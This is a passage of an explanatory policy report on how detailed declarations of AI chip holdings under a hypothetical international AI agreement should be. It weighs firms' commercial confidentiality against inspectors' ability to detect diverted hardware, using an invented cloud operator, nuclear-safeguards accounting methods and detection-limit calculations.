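# How detailed should declarations of AI compute be? Commercial confidentiality against the detection of diversion

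## What is a compute declaration, and what units can it count in?

A compute declaration is a statement to an authority of how much AI computing hardware someone holds, what kind it is, and where it is. "Compute" means computing power. Most of the computing power that matters for AI is in AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centers. If states ever agree to limit AI development, they will probably ask for compute declarations early on, because nobody can check a limit on hardware without knowing who has it.

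No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Most of the detailed thinking about declarations comes from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability.

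### Why an agreement would count hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider chips the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects. Chips are also expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

The number of chips a firm has limits how much computing it can do in a given time. Training runs, which produce models, are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations they take. That number cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the running time. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so an authority that knows how many chips a firm has can work out how quickly the firm could exceed that limit.

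New advanced chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. Chips already in use are harder to track, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most of them to enter a control regime through declarations when the agreement starts. They cite a worldwide stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of these to an owning company, but outside researchers have traced only about 15% of the stock to specific facilities.

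### Who declares what, and to whom

Under the draft treaty, each state would submit its declaration to a Coalition Technical Body, an international staff answering to a council of the United States and China. A body that receives and checks declarations is generally called an inspectorate. Companies own most of the chips, so a state would first have to collect the figures from its firms.

States would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and would update it at least every 90 days. (One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an AI chip made by NVIDIA.) The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects, the links that let chips work together on one task. A state would give 14 days' notice before transferring chips, even within its own borders. Broken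 chips would count as working ones until the technical body had arranged for their destruction to be certified.

At a minimum, a declaration needs a quantity, a type, a place, a date and an owner. The quantity means little without the type. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, is a data center project for the AI company OpenAI. Glenn Lockwood, whose website catalogs large computing systems, reports a plan for up to 50,000 chips in each of eight buildings there, or at most 400,000 in total. The research group Epoch AI rates the same site at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, so each chip has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s.

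Dates matter because sites change quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts (MW). Later that month, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW. Both figures are estimates of IT power, the capacity the computing hardware needs, excluding cooling. A 90-day-old register could miss a change of that size.

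The owner, operator and user of the chips can also be different companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the Abilene chips but not as the operator of the facility, and OpenAI is the user. Scher and colleagues don't include the owner in their register's required fields. A working agreement would have to specify which of these companies is responsible for the count.

A declaration in this sense covers only the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out separate checks for what the chips are doing. By "declared" they mean self-reported, preferably through technologies that protect confidentiality. One candidate is a cryptographic commitment, which hides a record now and prevents it from being changed later. Self-reported figures need checking, and the low-tech way is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms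 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a data center and set up cameras to make sure that none leave.

### The units

A declaration gives one total for each accounting unit, which may be as small as a chip or as large as a cloud region. The size of the unit determines the declaration's level of detail, or granularity. Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice when they set the boundaries of a material balance area, within which they compare the amount of material present with the amounts that have entered and left.

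A chip is a single processor. An H100 needs about 1 kilowatt (kW) by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule that 10 MW supports about 10,000 of them. Newer chips need more.

A rack is a cabinet of servers wired together. NVIDIA is now bringing its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack into full production. It holds 72 AI chips and 36 general-purpose processors, according to the cloud company Lambda. Racks of the previous generation, Blackwell, also hold 72 AI chips and draw around 130 kW, judging by the Meta cluster described next.

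A data hall is a room or section of a data center with its own racks, power and cooling. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) records 83,000 Blackwell chips and 150 MW across five buildings of four halls each. An average hall there has about 4,150 chips in 58 racks and draws 7.5 MW.

A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site. Abilene's eight buildings have about 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW together, to run at most those 400,000 chips. The boundary of a campus is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is to count buildings as one campus if they are less than 10 km apart and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them.

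A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider sells to customers as one location, such as Amazon's Northern Virginia region. Cloud companies don't usually publish how many AI chips a region holds, so any figure is a guess. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers average about 160 MW of IT power. A region with two average sites would have about 320 MW, enough for roughly 160,000 chips at 2 kW each.

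### An example operator

The worked examples from here on use an invented firm, called the example operator. It runs one cloud region with two campuses, and each of its racks holds 72 Blackwell chips.

| Accounting unit | Made up of | Chips in each | Units in total | Approximate power of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | – | 1 | 144,000 | 1.8 kW |
| Rack | 72 chips | 72 | 2,000 | 130 kW |
| Data hall | 250 racks | 18,000 | 8 | 32.5 MW |
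| Campus | 4 halls | 72,000 | 2 | 130 MW |
| Cloud region | 2 campuses | 144,000 | 1 | 260 MW |

The halls are large. Each holds slightly more than a whole building of Meta's cluster, which makes the firm simpler than most real ones.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, one rack counts as 180, more than eleven times the size at which the draft treaty would begin to require monitoring. Running at half its theoretical speed, that rack would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 130 days, and the whole region would reach it in about an hour and a half. The loss of a single rack, 0.05% of the operator's hardware, could therefore matter under an agreement with limits this strict, but it would matter far less under one that applied only to clusters of many thousands of chips.

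### Who reads the declaration

What a firm loses by disclosing its compute depends on who reads the declaration, because an inspectorate, a rival state and the public would each use the same information differently.

An inspectorate uses the figures to plan its checks, and it can promise to keep them secret. A rival state would want them to learn how much computing power the other side has, how fast it is growing and which buildings matter most. A rival state can also help run the inspectorate. In the draft treaty, the United States and China make up the initial council above the technical body, and the parties themselves monitor the declared chips. American and Chinese firms whose figures went to such an inspectorate would have to consider the possibility that the other country's officials would see them.

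The public, which includes competitors, customers, suppliers and thieves, can already learn a good deal about big sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimates built from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and the group reports that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For one of the example operator's campuses, which has a true value of 130 MW, an outside estimate would fall between 93 and 182 MW about 80% of the time. Publishing the exact total would refine what competitors already roughly know, but publishing the contents of each hall would reveal information that satellite images don't show.

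Intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers better than Epoch can. Scher and colleagues think these agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. If so, telling a rival state the location of a big campus reveals little, though that may not be true of small sites or of what is inside the buildings.

### What a declaration might be meant to catch

Diversion means using declared hardware, or its computing time, for a purpose that the agreement forbids or that the operator has not disclosed. In US export control, the word usually means chips reaching a forbidden buyer or country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since November 19, that cites this risk. Reallocation is a broader term for moving hardware between places or giving it other work. Operators do this routinely, and it is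 diversion only if the new use is forbidden or undisclosed.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized AI development. For judging a declaration, it helps instead to distinguish five things that can happen to the hardware, because they determine which totals change.

The simplest kind of diversion is removing chips from the site. Suppose someone moves ten racks from one of the example operator's halls to an undeclared warehouse. The true count falls by 720 chips in the hall, on the campus and in the region, but the register does not change.

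If a firm moves ten racks from one hall to another on the same campus, both hall totals change but the campus total does not. The reason is usually ordinary, such as a repair or a new customer. But a firm that had already lost ten racks from one hall could hide the loss by bringing in racks from the hall next door before inspectors arrived, then returning them in time for the next visit.

In substitution, the operator removes 720 working chips and leaves broken, older or dummy ones in their place, so the number of objects in the racks is still correct. To detect this, an inspector would have to check types and serial numbers, or test whether the chips work. The draft treaty's rule on broken chips addresses a related problem, because an operator that could write off broken chips without verification could also write off chips that still work.

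In undeclared addition, by contrast, chips arrive that the register does not list. They may go into a building that the inspectorate knows well. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned to frontier AI in early 2025. At the start of 2026, its power was forecast to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by the end of the year. Meta's expansion was public knowledge, but an old, familiar site can evidently hold a great deal of new hardware.

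The last event is a change of use in which no chips move. Someone switches the 18,000 chips in a hall from answering users' questions to a forbidden training run, and every total and serial number in the declaration stays correct. The chips' user can also be different from their owner. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. For changes of use, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. A hardware declaration does not contain this record of activity.

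### The conflict

If a firm declares its compute by chip or rack, inspectors can compare the declaration with what they find when a rack goes missing or turns up in another hall. Anyone who reads it can also learn about the firm's purchases and layout, and perhaps its customers and plans. A single total for the region would keep most of that private, but the example operator could then move racks between its two campuses all year without changing the figure, and an inspector looking for one missing rack would have 2,000 places to check. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

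## What would each level of detail reveal about a firm?

A declaration by chip reveals more than a declaration by region, because anyone with the chip records can add them up to get the totals for each rack, hall, campus and region. A firm's concern is how much each finer level of detail would add to what its rivals already know. No public register of this kind exists, so what rivals would conclude from one has to be inferred from how firms buy, install and rent out hardware.

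### From chips to regions

Chip records would show which suppliers a firm depends on and how many chips of its own design it uses. Rivals already know the general pattern. According to Epoch AI, Google uses its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, while Meta, xAI and Microsoft mainly use NVIDIA's.

The volumes are much less certain. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the estimates for Amazon's Trainium are the least certain. Even the estimates for NVIDIA, the best documented supplier, can be off by about 15%. NVIDIA disclosed that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million. An exact count of Google's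 or Amazon's in-house chips would therefore be valuable to NVIDIA, which could see how much business it was losing to them.

The type of chip reveals a firm's mix of suppliers, and a declaration can include the type at any level of detail. A regional total broken down by chip model would reveal the same mix as a list of individual chips, but a total in H100-equivalents would hide it. The example operator's region comes to 360,000 H100-equivalents, which could be 144,000 Blackwell chips or about 157,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. However, inspectors couldn't check that figure by counting chips unless they also knew the types.

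Rack records add little if they contain only chip totals. The example operator's would be 2,000 lines, each listing 72 chips, and a rival who knew the size of a hall could guess them, because the 72-chip rack is by far the most common form for Blackwell chips. The records become sensitive when they include interconnects, as the draft treaty's register would. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so a fast network joining 1,000 racks suggests that the firm is building for training, while the same racks in small, separate groups suggest that it mainly runs finished models for users. That work can be spread across sites. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) said the hardware in its new capacity for running Meta's models would go to multiple locations.

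A rival can use hall records to identify a customer they don't name. Suppose the example operator leases one of its 32.5 MW halls to an AI developer. If the developer has told investors that it will take about 32 MW in the area from the spring, and one hall fills up that spring, a rival can connect the hall to the developer. Real announcements contain similar clues. CoreWeave said that Meta's capacity would include some of the first Vera Rubin systems, so a hall full of Vera Rubin racks in an early CoreWeave declaration might well be Meta's.

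This kind of matching depends on how closely the lease corresponds to the accounting unit. It fails if several customers share a hall or if one customer's chips are spread over many halls. If one customer leases a whole campus, the campus total is enough to make the match.

A campus total shows a firm's scale, which a rival can use to estimate its spending. Epoch AI assumes $26 billion of servers and network equipment for each gigawatt of IT power, which gives about $3.4 billion for one of the example operator's 130 MW campuses. Pricing the campus's 1,000 racks gives a similar figure. Epoch AI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts a 72-chip Blackwell rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, which comes to $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion for the campus. A rival would therefore learn little more about spending from a rack count than from the site's power.

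A regional total reveals less about any one site, but it shows how much computing power a provider can offer in that area. That would help a competitor decide where to build or cut prices.

Successive reports also show how fast a firm is installing hardware. Suppose the example operator is still filling its last hall and declares 60 racks there in January, 120 in April and 180 in July. A rival could work out that the firm adds about 20 racks a month and will run out of space in the autumn. Quarterly regional totals would show the same pace, 4,320 more chips each time. Campus or hall totals would also show where the chips were going, for example if the firm was moving its newest chips to one campus and leaving the other with ageing hardware.

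### Who would be harmed

Competitors could use all of this to bid for the same customers, copy a network design or judge when a firm will be short of capacity. But information about scale goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site a year ago would have had less than a third of the capacity of today's largest. Information about a firm's mix of suppliers and network design probably stays useful to rivals for longer.

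A declaration could harm customers in a different way, by revealing how much computing power they rent, from whom and since when. It wouldn't reveal their data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, so that even the provider can't read what they store. Counting hardware doesn't weaken that protection. But an AI developer preparing a large training run may want to hide the run's size and timing from other developers, and its cloud provider has usually promised to keep these details confidential.

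The third harm is to security. Detailed records could help a thief find racks worth more than $3 million each, or help a saboteur identify the most important building. The largest sites are already easy to find, but records of their contents could also show an attacker which hall serves a particular AI developer, or which hardware and network equipment to search for flaws. It is hard to say how much this would help an attacker, and it would depend on whether the records also gave the position of each rack.

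### What outsiders can already work out

Outsiders estimate the size of a campus largely from its cooling. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and most modern AI data centers remove it with large units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts these units and their fans on satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and subtracts an allowance for other equipment to get the IT power. If nobody has disclosed the chips, it infers their type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs to estimate how many there are. Air-quality permits provide a check because they list the backup generators, which often have enough capacity for the site's peak demand.

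Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, within the group's usual margin of a factor of 1.4. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since the group had adjusted it using the same reference data. Estimates based on equipment specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI at first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

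Abilene shows how much outsiders can learn when there are many sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows the site building by building, from the opening of the first in September 2025 to the last two in November 2026. Epoch AI's six sources for the total power of one building, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that its customer now had six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. That is six times the 103 MW that the developer, Crusoe, had reported for each building.

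Even at Abilene, the estimates are weaker for what is inside the buildings. A Texas state filing mentions four data halls in the second building, but Epoch AI's entry doesn't give a chip count for any hall. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses two kinds of Blackwell chip, the B200 and the B300, but doesn't say how many of each. It extrapolated the opening date of the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took. A quarterly declaration by hall would show how many chips of each kind were in each hall and when the last two buildings opened.

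Other sites are much less well known. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is much higher than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15%, which is a share of chips, not computing power, and the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number. Sites below 100 MW are the most likely to be missing. If a firm has many small sites, competitors could learn something new even from campus totals.

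Competitors can also buy better information. SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centers that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Companies use the model for purposes such as forecasting and business intelligence.

Public sources can reveal a firm's future growth before a declaration does, because a building permit describes halls that don't exist yet, while a register lists chips that have arrived. But plans change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft became Crusoe's partner for the 900 MW site next door.

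### What firms still keep secret

Firms ask local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to keep the early stages of a project confidential. A sociologist and a student at the University of Mary Washington sent freedom of information requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center and found at least one NDA in 25 of 31, according to EagleEye's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) reports that Amazon's 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, barred the county from revealing even that the two were in talks, subject to public-records law.

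Secrecy can get a developer better deals on land and subsidies, or let it play one location off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Those negotiations are over by the time chips arrive, so a declaration of installed hardware would do them little harm. But developers also want to protect the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans, according to Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026). Of these, hall and rack records might expose the tenants and the engineering plans.

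This secrecy is weakening under public pressure. During 2026 Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI each said they would stop using NDAs with local governments, although OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The pledges don't always bind partners or contractors. Saxena cites an OpenAI project in Wisconsin that is still subject to two confidentiality agreements signed by its partners. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against such NDAs by August, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. If the companies keep their promises, the location and size of a campus will become public earlier, and firms will have less to lose by declaring them.

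Supply contracts show more precisely what firms protect once the hardware is installed. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI makes its own existence and terms confidential, along with all order forms, which are separate documents specifying the amount and type of hardware that OpenAI reserves. The public copy, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator, names OpenAI but redacts some passages, including the caps on liability. If OpenAI rented a whole hall, declaring a total for that hall would come close to publishing the quantity in one of the order forms.

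CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI wouldn't prevent a declaration that the law required. CoreWeave would have to make reasonable efforts to warn OpenAI, which could then challenge the demand. CoreWeave could disclose only what its lawyers considered legally necessary, and would have to try to get the recipient to keep it confidential. A firm bound by such terms would probably read a vague declaration rule as narrowly as it could. A voluntary declaration that revealed OpenAI's confidential information would need OpenAI's written consent. Mistakes could be expensive, because the contract's liability cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality.

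CoreWeave also agreed that it may compile aggregated statistics, on matters such as uptime and capacity use, only if nobody could use them to discover OpenAI's confidential information. By that standard, a regional total covering several customers would probably be acceptable, but the total for a hall with a single customer might not be.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has the same notice about omitted information. The agreement also bars CoreWeave from telling outsiders, including regulators, about a security incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires disclosure. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) states that information was redacted because publishing it would probably cause the company competitive harm.

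### Where a declaration would add most

For a firm that rents large sites to several customers, moving from campus totals to hall totals would probably reveal the most. Competitors can already estimate the total for one of the example operator's campuses, so knowing the exact figure would rarely change what they do. They have no comparable estimate for each of the campus's four halls, and those totals could show which customer had arrived, when, and with how many chips. This ranking is an inference, since no real register exists to test it on.

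The most sensitive level of detail would differ between firms. OpenAI is publicly known to be the user at Abilene, so hall totals there would expose no new customer, and the network details in rack records might be more sensitive. Google and Amazon might worry most about declaring chips by type, even in a single total for a region. For an operator whose sites are small or hard to assess from overhead images, the campus total could be the biggest disclosure.

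## What could go undetected inside a unit of each size?

In a large accounting unit, movements cancel out and a small loss can look like an ordinary error in the records. How much this matters depends on how many chips a violator would need.

### Which events change which totals

The table applies the five events to ten of the example operator's racks, which hold 720 chips. It shows how a full count would then differ from the declaration.

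| Event | Chip records | Rack totals | Hall totals | Campus totals | Region total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the site | 720 chips missing | 10 racks missing | One hall 720 lower | One campus 720 lower | 720 lower |
| Move to another hall on the same campus | 720 wrong locations | 10 wrong locations, 72 chips still in each | One hall 720 lower, one 720 higher | No change | No change |
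| Substitution with dummies | Serial numbers or types don't match | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Undeclared addition to a hall | 720 unlisted chips | 10 unlisted racks | One hall 720 higher | One campus 720 higher | 720 higher |
| Change of use | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Moving racks within a unit never changes that unit's total, because one part gains what another loses. The example operator has eight halls, so it could move racks between 28 pairs of halls. Any such move would change the hall totals, but campus totals would change only for the 16 pairs with one hall on each campus. The regional total would never change.

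These movements matter if the agreement treats two halls differently, for example by allowing training in one and only the running of finished models in the other. They also matter if inspectors count the halls on different days, because the operator can then cover a loss in one hall with racks borrowed from another.

Nuclear inspectors have to plan for the same trick. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists borrowing material from other facilities during an inspection as a way to conceal a diversion. Data centre inspectors can prevent this by counting all the halls at once, or by using seals and cameras to avoid counting anything twice. Disconnecting ten racks from their power, cooling and network overnight would be hard work, so borrowing is probably a bigger risk when visits are weeks apart.

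If an operator replaces real items with dummies, the total count stays the same, whatever the size of the unit it covers. The IAEA gives the nuclear example of dummy fuel assemblies that replace real ones. Even records of individual chips help only if inspectors examine the chips themselves, since an operator could put a genuine serial number on a broken chip.

A larger unit can be better only for detecting undeclared additions. If the operator installs ten racks in a converted storeroom between two halls, every hall total stays correct. Inspectors counting the whole campus would find 720 more chips than declared, provided they could enter every room.

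### Why honest records don't match the count

So far, we have assumed that any difference between the declaration and the count means something happened to the hardware. But even an honest operator's records would often be slightly wrong.

Inspectors compare the amount that should be present according to the records, which the IAEA calls the book inventory, with a new physical count. The book inventory is the last physical count, plus everything that has arrived since, minus everything that has left. The discrepancy is the book inventory minus the new count.

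For example, one of the operator's halls might start a quarter with 17,640 chips, receive 360 and send 90 away for repair. Its books would then show 17,910. If inspectors find 17,780, the discrepancy is 130 chips. Technicians might have moved a 72-chip rack next door on the last day of the quarter, and replaced some failed servers with spares but not yet recorded the removal of 58 chips. Inspectors can also find more chips than the books show, when racks arrive before their paperwork.

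The IAEA distinguishes between material that inspectors can count as separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and bulk material, such as powder or liquid. Accounts for items should balance exactly, and any difference indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that needs investigating. Bulk accounts almost never balance, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore applies its statistical tests of the balance only to bulk material.

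Chips are items, so in principle their accounts should balance exactly too. If the inspectorate has a list of serial numbers, it can ask the operator to explain each missing chip. But if the operator declares only totals, the inspectorate sees a discrepancy of 130 without knowing which chips are involved, much as it would with a tank of liquid. Declaring in larger units makes an item account more like a bulk account, and statistics become useful.

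The calculations below assume that an honest hall's discrepancies average zero and have a standard deviation of 200 chips, so about two-thirds of them fall between −200 and +200. The standard deviation is an invented figure. It equals 1.1% of a full hall, about the same as the 1% that the IAEA expects for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, where much of the material is in solution. A company that labels every chip could probably do better. The limits are proportional to the standard deviation, so reducing it to 20 chips would make them all ten times smaller.

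### How large a loss could hide among the errors

An inspectorate has to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an investigation. It will keep accusing honest operators if it sets the threshold too low and miss real losses if it sets it too high.

Suppose a 5% chance of a false alarm is acceptable. If errors follow a normal distribution, the discrepancy in a hall with no missing chips exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 200 chips, the alarm level is therefore 329 chips. A loss of exactly 329 chips would set off the alarm only half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the discrepancy as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. This total, known as the detection limit, is about 3.3 standard deviations, which for a hall is about 660 chips, or nine racks.

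A smaller loss would probably go undetected, though the violator would still run some risk. If one rack of 72 chips is missing, the chance of an alarm is about 10%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

For larger units, the amount that could go undetected depends on whether the halls' errors are independent. If they are, some cancel out, and the standard deviation for eight halls is 200 × √8, or about 566 chips. If all the halls make the same error at the same time, for example because one company database records every delivery a week late, none cancel and the standard deviation is 200 × 8, or 1,600 chips.

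| Total checked | Standard deviation | Alarm level | Detection limit | Chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 200 | 329 | 658 | Over 99.9% |
| Campus, independent errors | 400 | 658 | 1,316 | 80% |
| Campus, errors moving together | 800 | 1,316 | 2,632 | 35% |
| Region, independent errors | 566 | 931 | 1,861 | 55% |
| Region, errors moving together | 1,600 | 2,632 | 5,264 | 15% |

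A loss of 1,000 chips from one hall would almost certainly show up in that hall's total, but the chance of missing it in the regional total ranges from roughly 50% to 85%. Although the regional total is more accurate in percentage terms when errors are independent, with a detection limit of 1.3% of the chips compared with 3.7% for a hall, a forbidden project needs a certain number of chips, whatever percentage of the region they make up.

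Real errors would probably fall between the two cases. The IAEA calls independent errors random and persistent errors systematic, and notes that repeated measurements reduce only random errors. Counting the region twice wouldn't reduce the error if both counts relied on the same faulty delivery records.

Some recording errors would affect accounts for small units but not for larger ones. If a technician moves a rack of 72 chips between halls and forgets to record it, one hall appears to have lost 72 chips and the other to have gained them, but the campus and regional totals remain correct. An operator that moves hardware often might therefore have inaccurate hall accounts but an accurate regional one, and would have to explain each false alarm that the hall accounts produced.

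More units also mean more tests. If the inspectorate checks eight halls every quarter with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, an honest operator can expect 1.6 false alarms a year. The IAEA generally sets the chance at a small value such as 1%, which would cut this to about one every three years but raise the detection limit for each hall from 660 chips to about 790. False alarms can also force the operator to reveal more confidential information, because inspectors may need to see more detailed records to resolve them.

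A patient violator could take fewer chips at a time. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion and guards against it partly by adding up discrepancies over several periods. Suppose 150 chips disappear from a hall every quarter. If the operator can write off the difference after each count and start again from the new figure, each check has only about a 19% chance of raising an alarm. If the inspectorate keeps a running total instead, the missing chips add up to 600 by the end of the year, and the chance of an alarm at that point is about 91%. Operators should therefore have to explain any difference before they reset their books.

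A violator might also prefer to keep bad records. If careless record-keeping raises a hall's standard deviation from 200 to 400 chips, its detection limit doubles to about 1,300 chips, and the operator could hide a larger loss. The IAEA has the same concern about plants with poor measurements, and compares each plant's uncertainty with an international standard. A compute agreement would probably need a similar standard, so that an operator with unusually large errors would have to improve its records or accept smaller accounting units.

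### How large a diversion would matter

Nuclear inspectors know roughly what size of loss they need to find. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. That amount is 8 kg for plutonium. AI chips have no such fixed amount, because fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time.

The number of chips needed for a forbidden training run is the number of operations in the run divided by the number one chip can perform in the time available. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, it would perform about 7.8 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 13,000 chips, fewer than one of the example operator's halls holds.

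| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 12,900 | 3,170 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,290 | 317 |
| 10²⁴ | 129 | 32 |

If an agreement only has to prevent runs of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, any of the totals would show that the necessary 13,000 chips had left, since even the regional total has a worst-case detection limit of 5,260. A violator who spread the run over a year would need 3,170 chips, and the regional total would reliably reveal their loss only if the halls' errors were mostly independent. For 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, hall totals would work, but the regional total would probably miss the loss too often to be acceptable. For the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, even hall totals are too coarse, because the missing hardware would fill less than two racks.

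Baker and colleagues set a higher cutoff than the draft treaty. They design their checks to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly so that inspectors don't have to intrude on smaller projects. With the assumed errors, hall totals would be adequate for detecting use on that scale, but regional totals might not be.

What could go undetected also depends on the time between checks. A 90-day run would fit between two quarterly counts if the operator could return the chips before the second one. With monthly counts, finishing the run and returning the chips in time would take three times as many chips, about 39,000, which would empty more than two halls. The IAEA similarly plans inspections using estimates of how quickly someone could turn diverted material into weapon components. These range from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low enriched uranium.

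### Is 10²⁶ still the right size?

California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. But Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer.

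McCandlish's statement accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on measuring AI progress by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan thinks a developer might in the future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶. Kaplan also thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for producing artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which models improve through trial and error. A violator that wanted to develop new methods, rather than just train one model, would therefore need more hardware than the table suggests.

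Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. In the example, this would reduce the diversion that matters from 13,000 chips to about 1,300, and the most suitable accounting unit would be the hall instead of the region.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for frameworks that rely on compute verification, and said that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One such framework, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption is much harder to satisfy if smaller clusters are enough.

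Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that "most" allows for larger runs, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could achieve the same result with a third as many, or about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a violator would still need a run of about 10²⁶ operations to match the best public models of mid-2026.

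The right size for an accounting unit may change quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the hardware needed for a given level of ability shrinks even if the chips don't improve. At that rate, a project that needs 13,000 chips now would need about 4,300 in a year, 1,400 in two years and 480 in three, which is below the example operator's detection limit for a hall. An agreement meant to prevent a particular ability would have to move to smaller accounting units or better records every few years, while one that only limited the number of operations could change more slowly.

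### Where the missing chips could go

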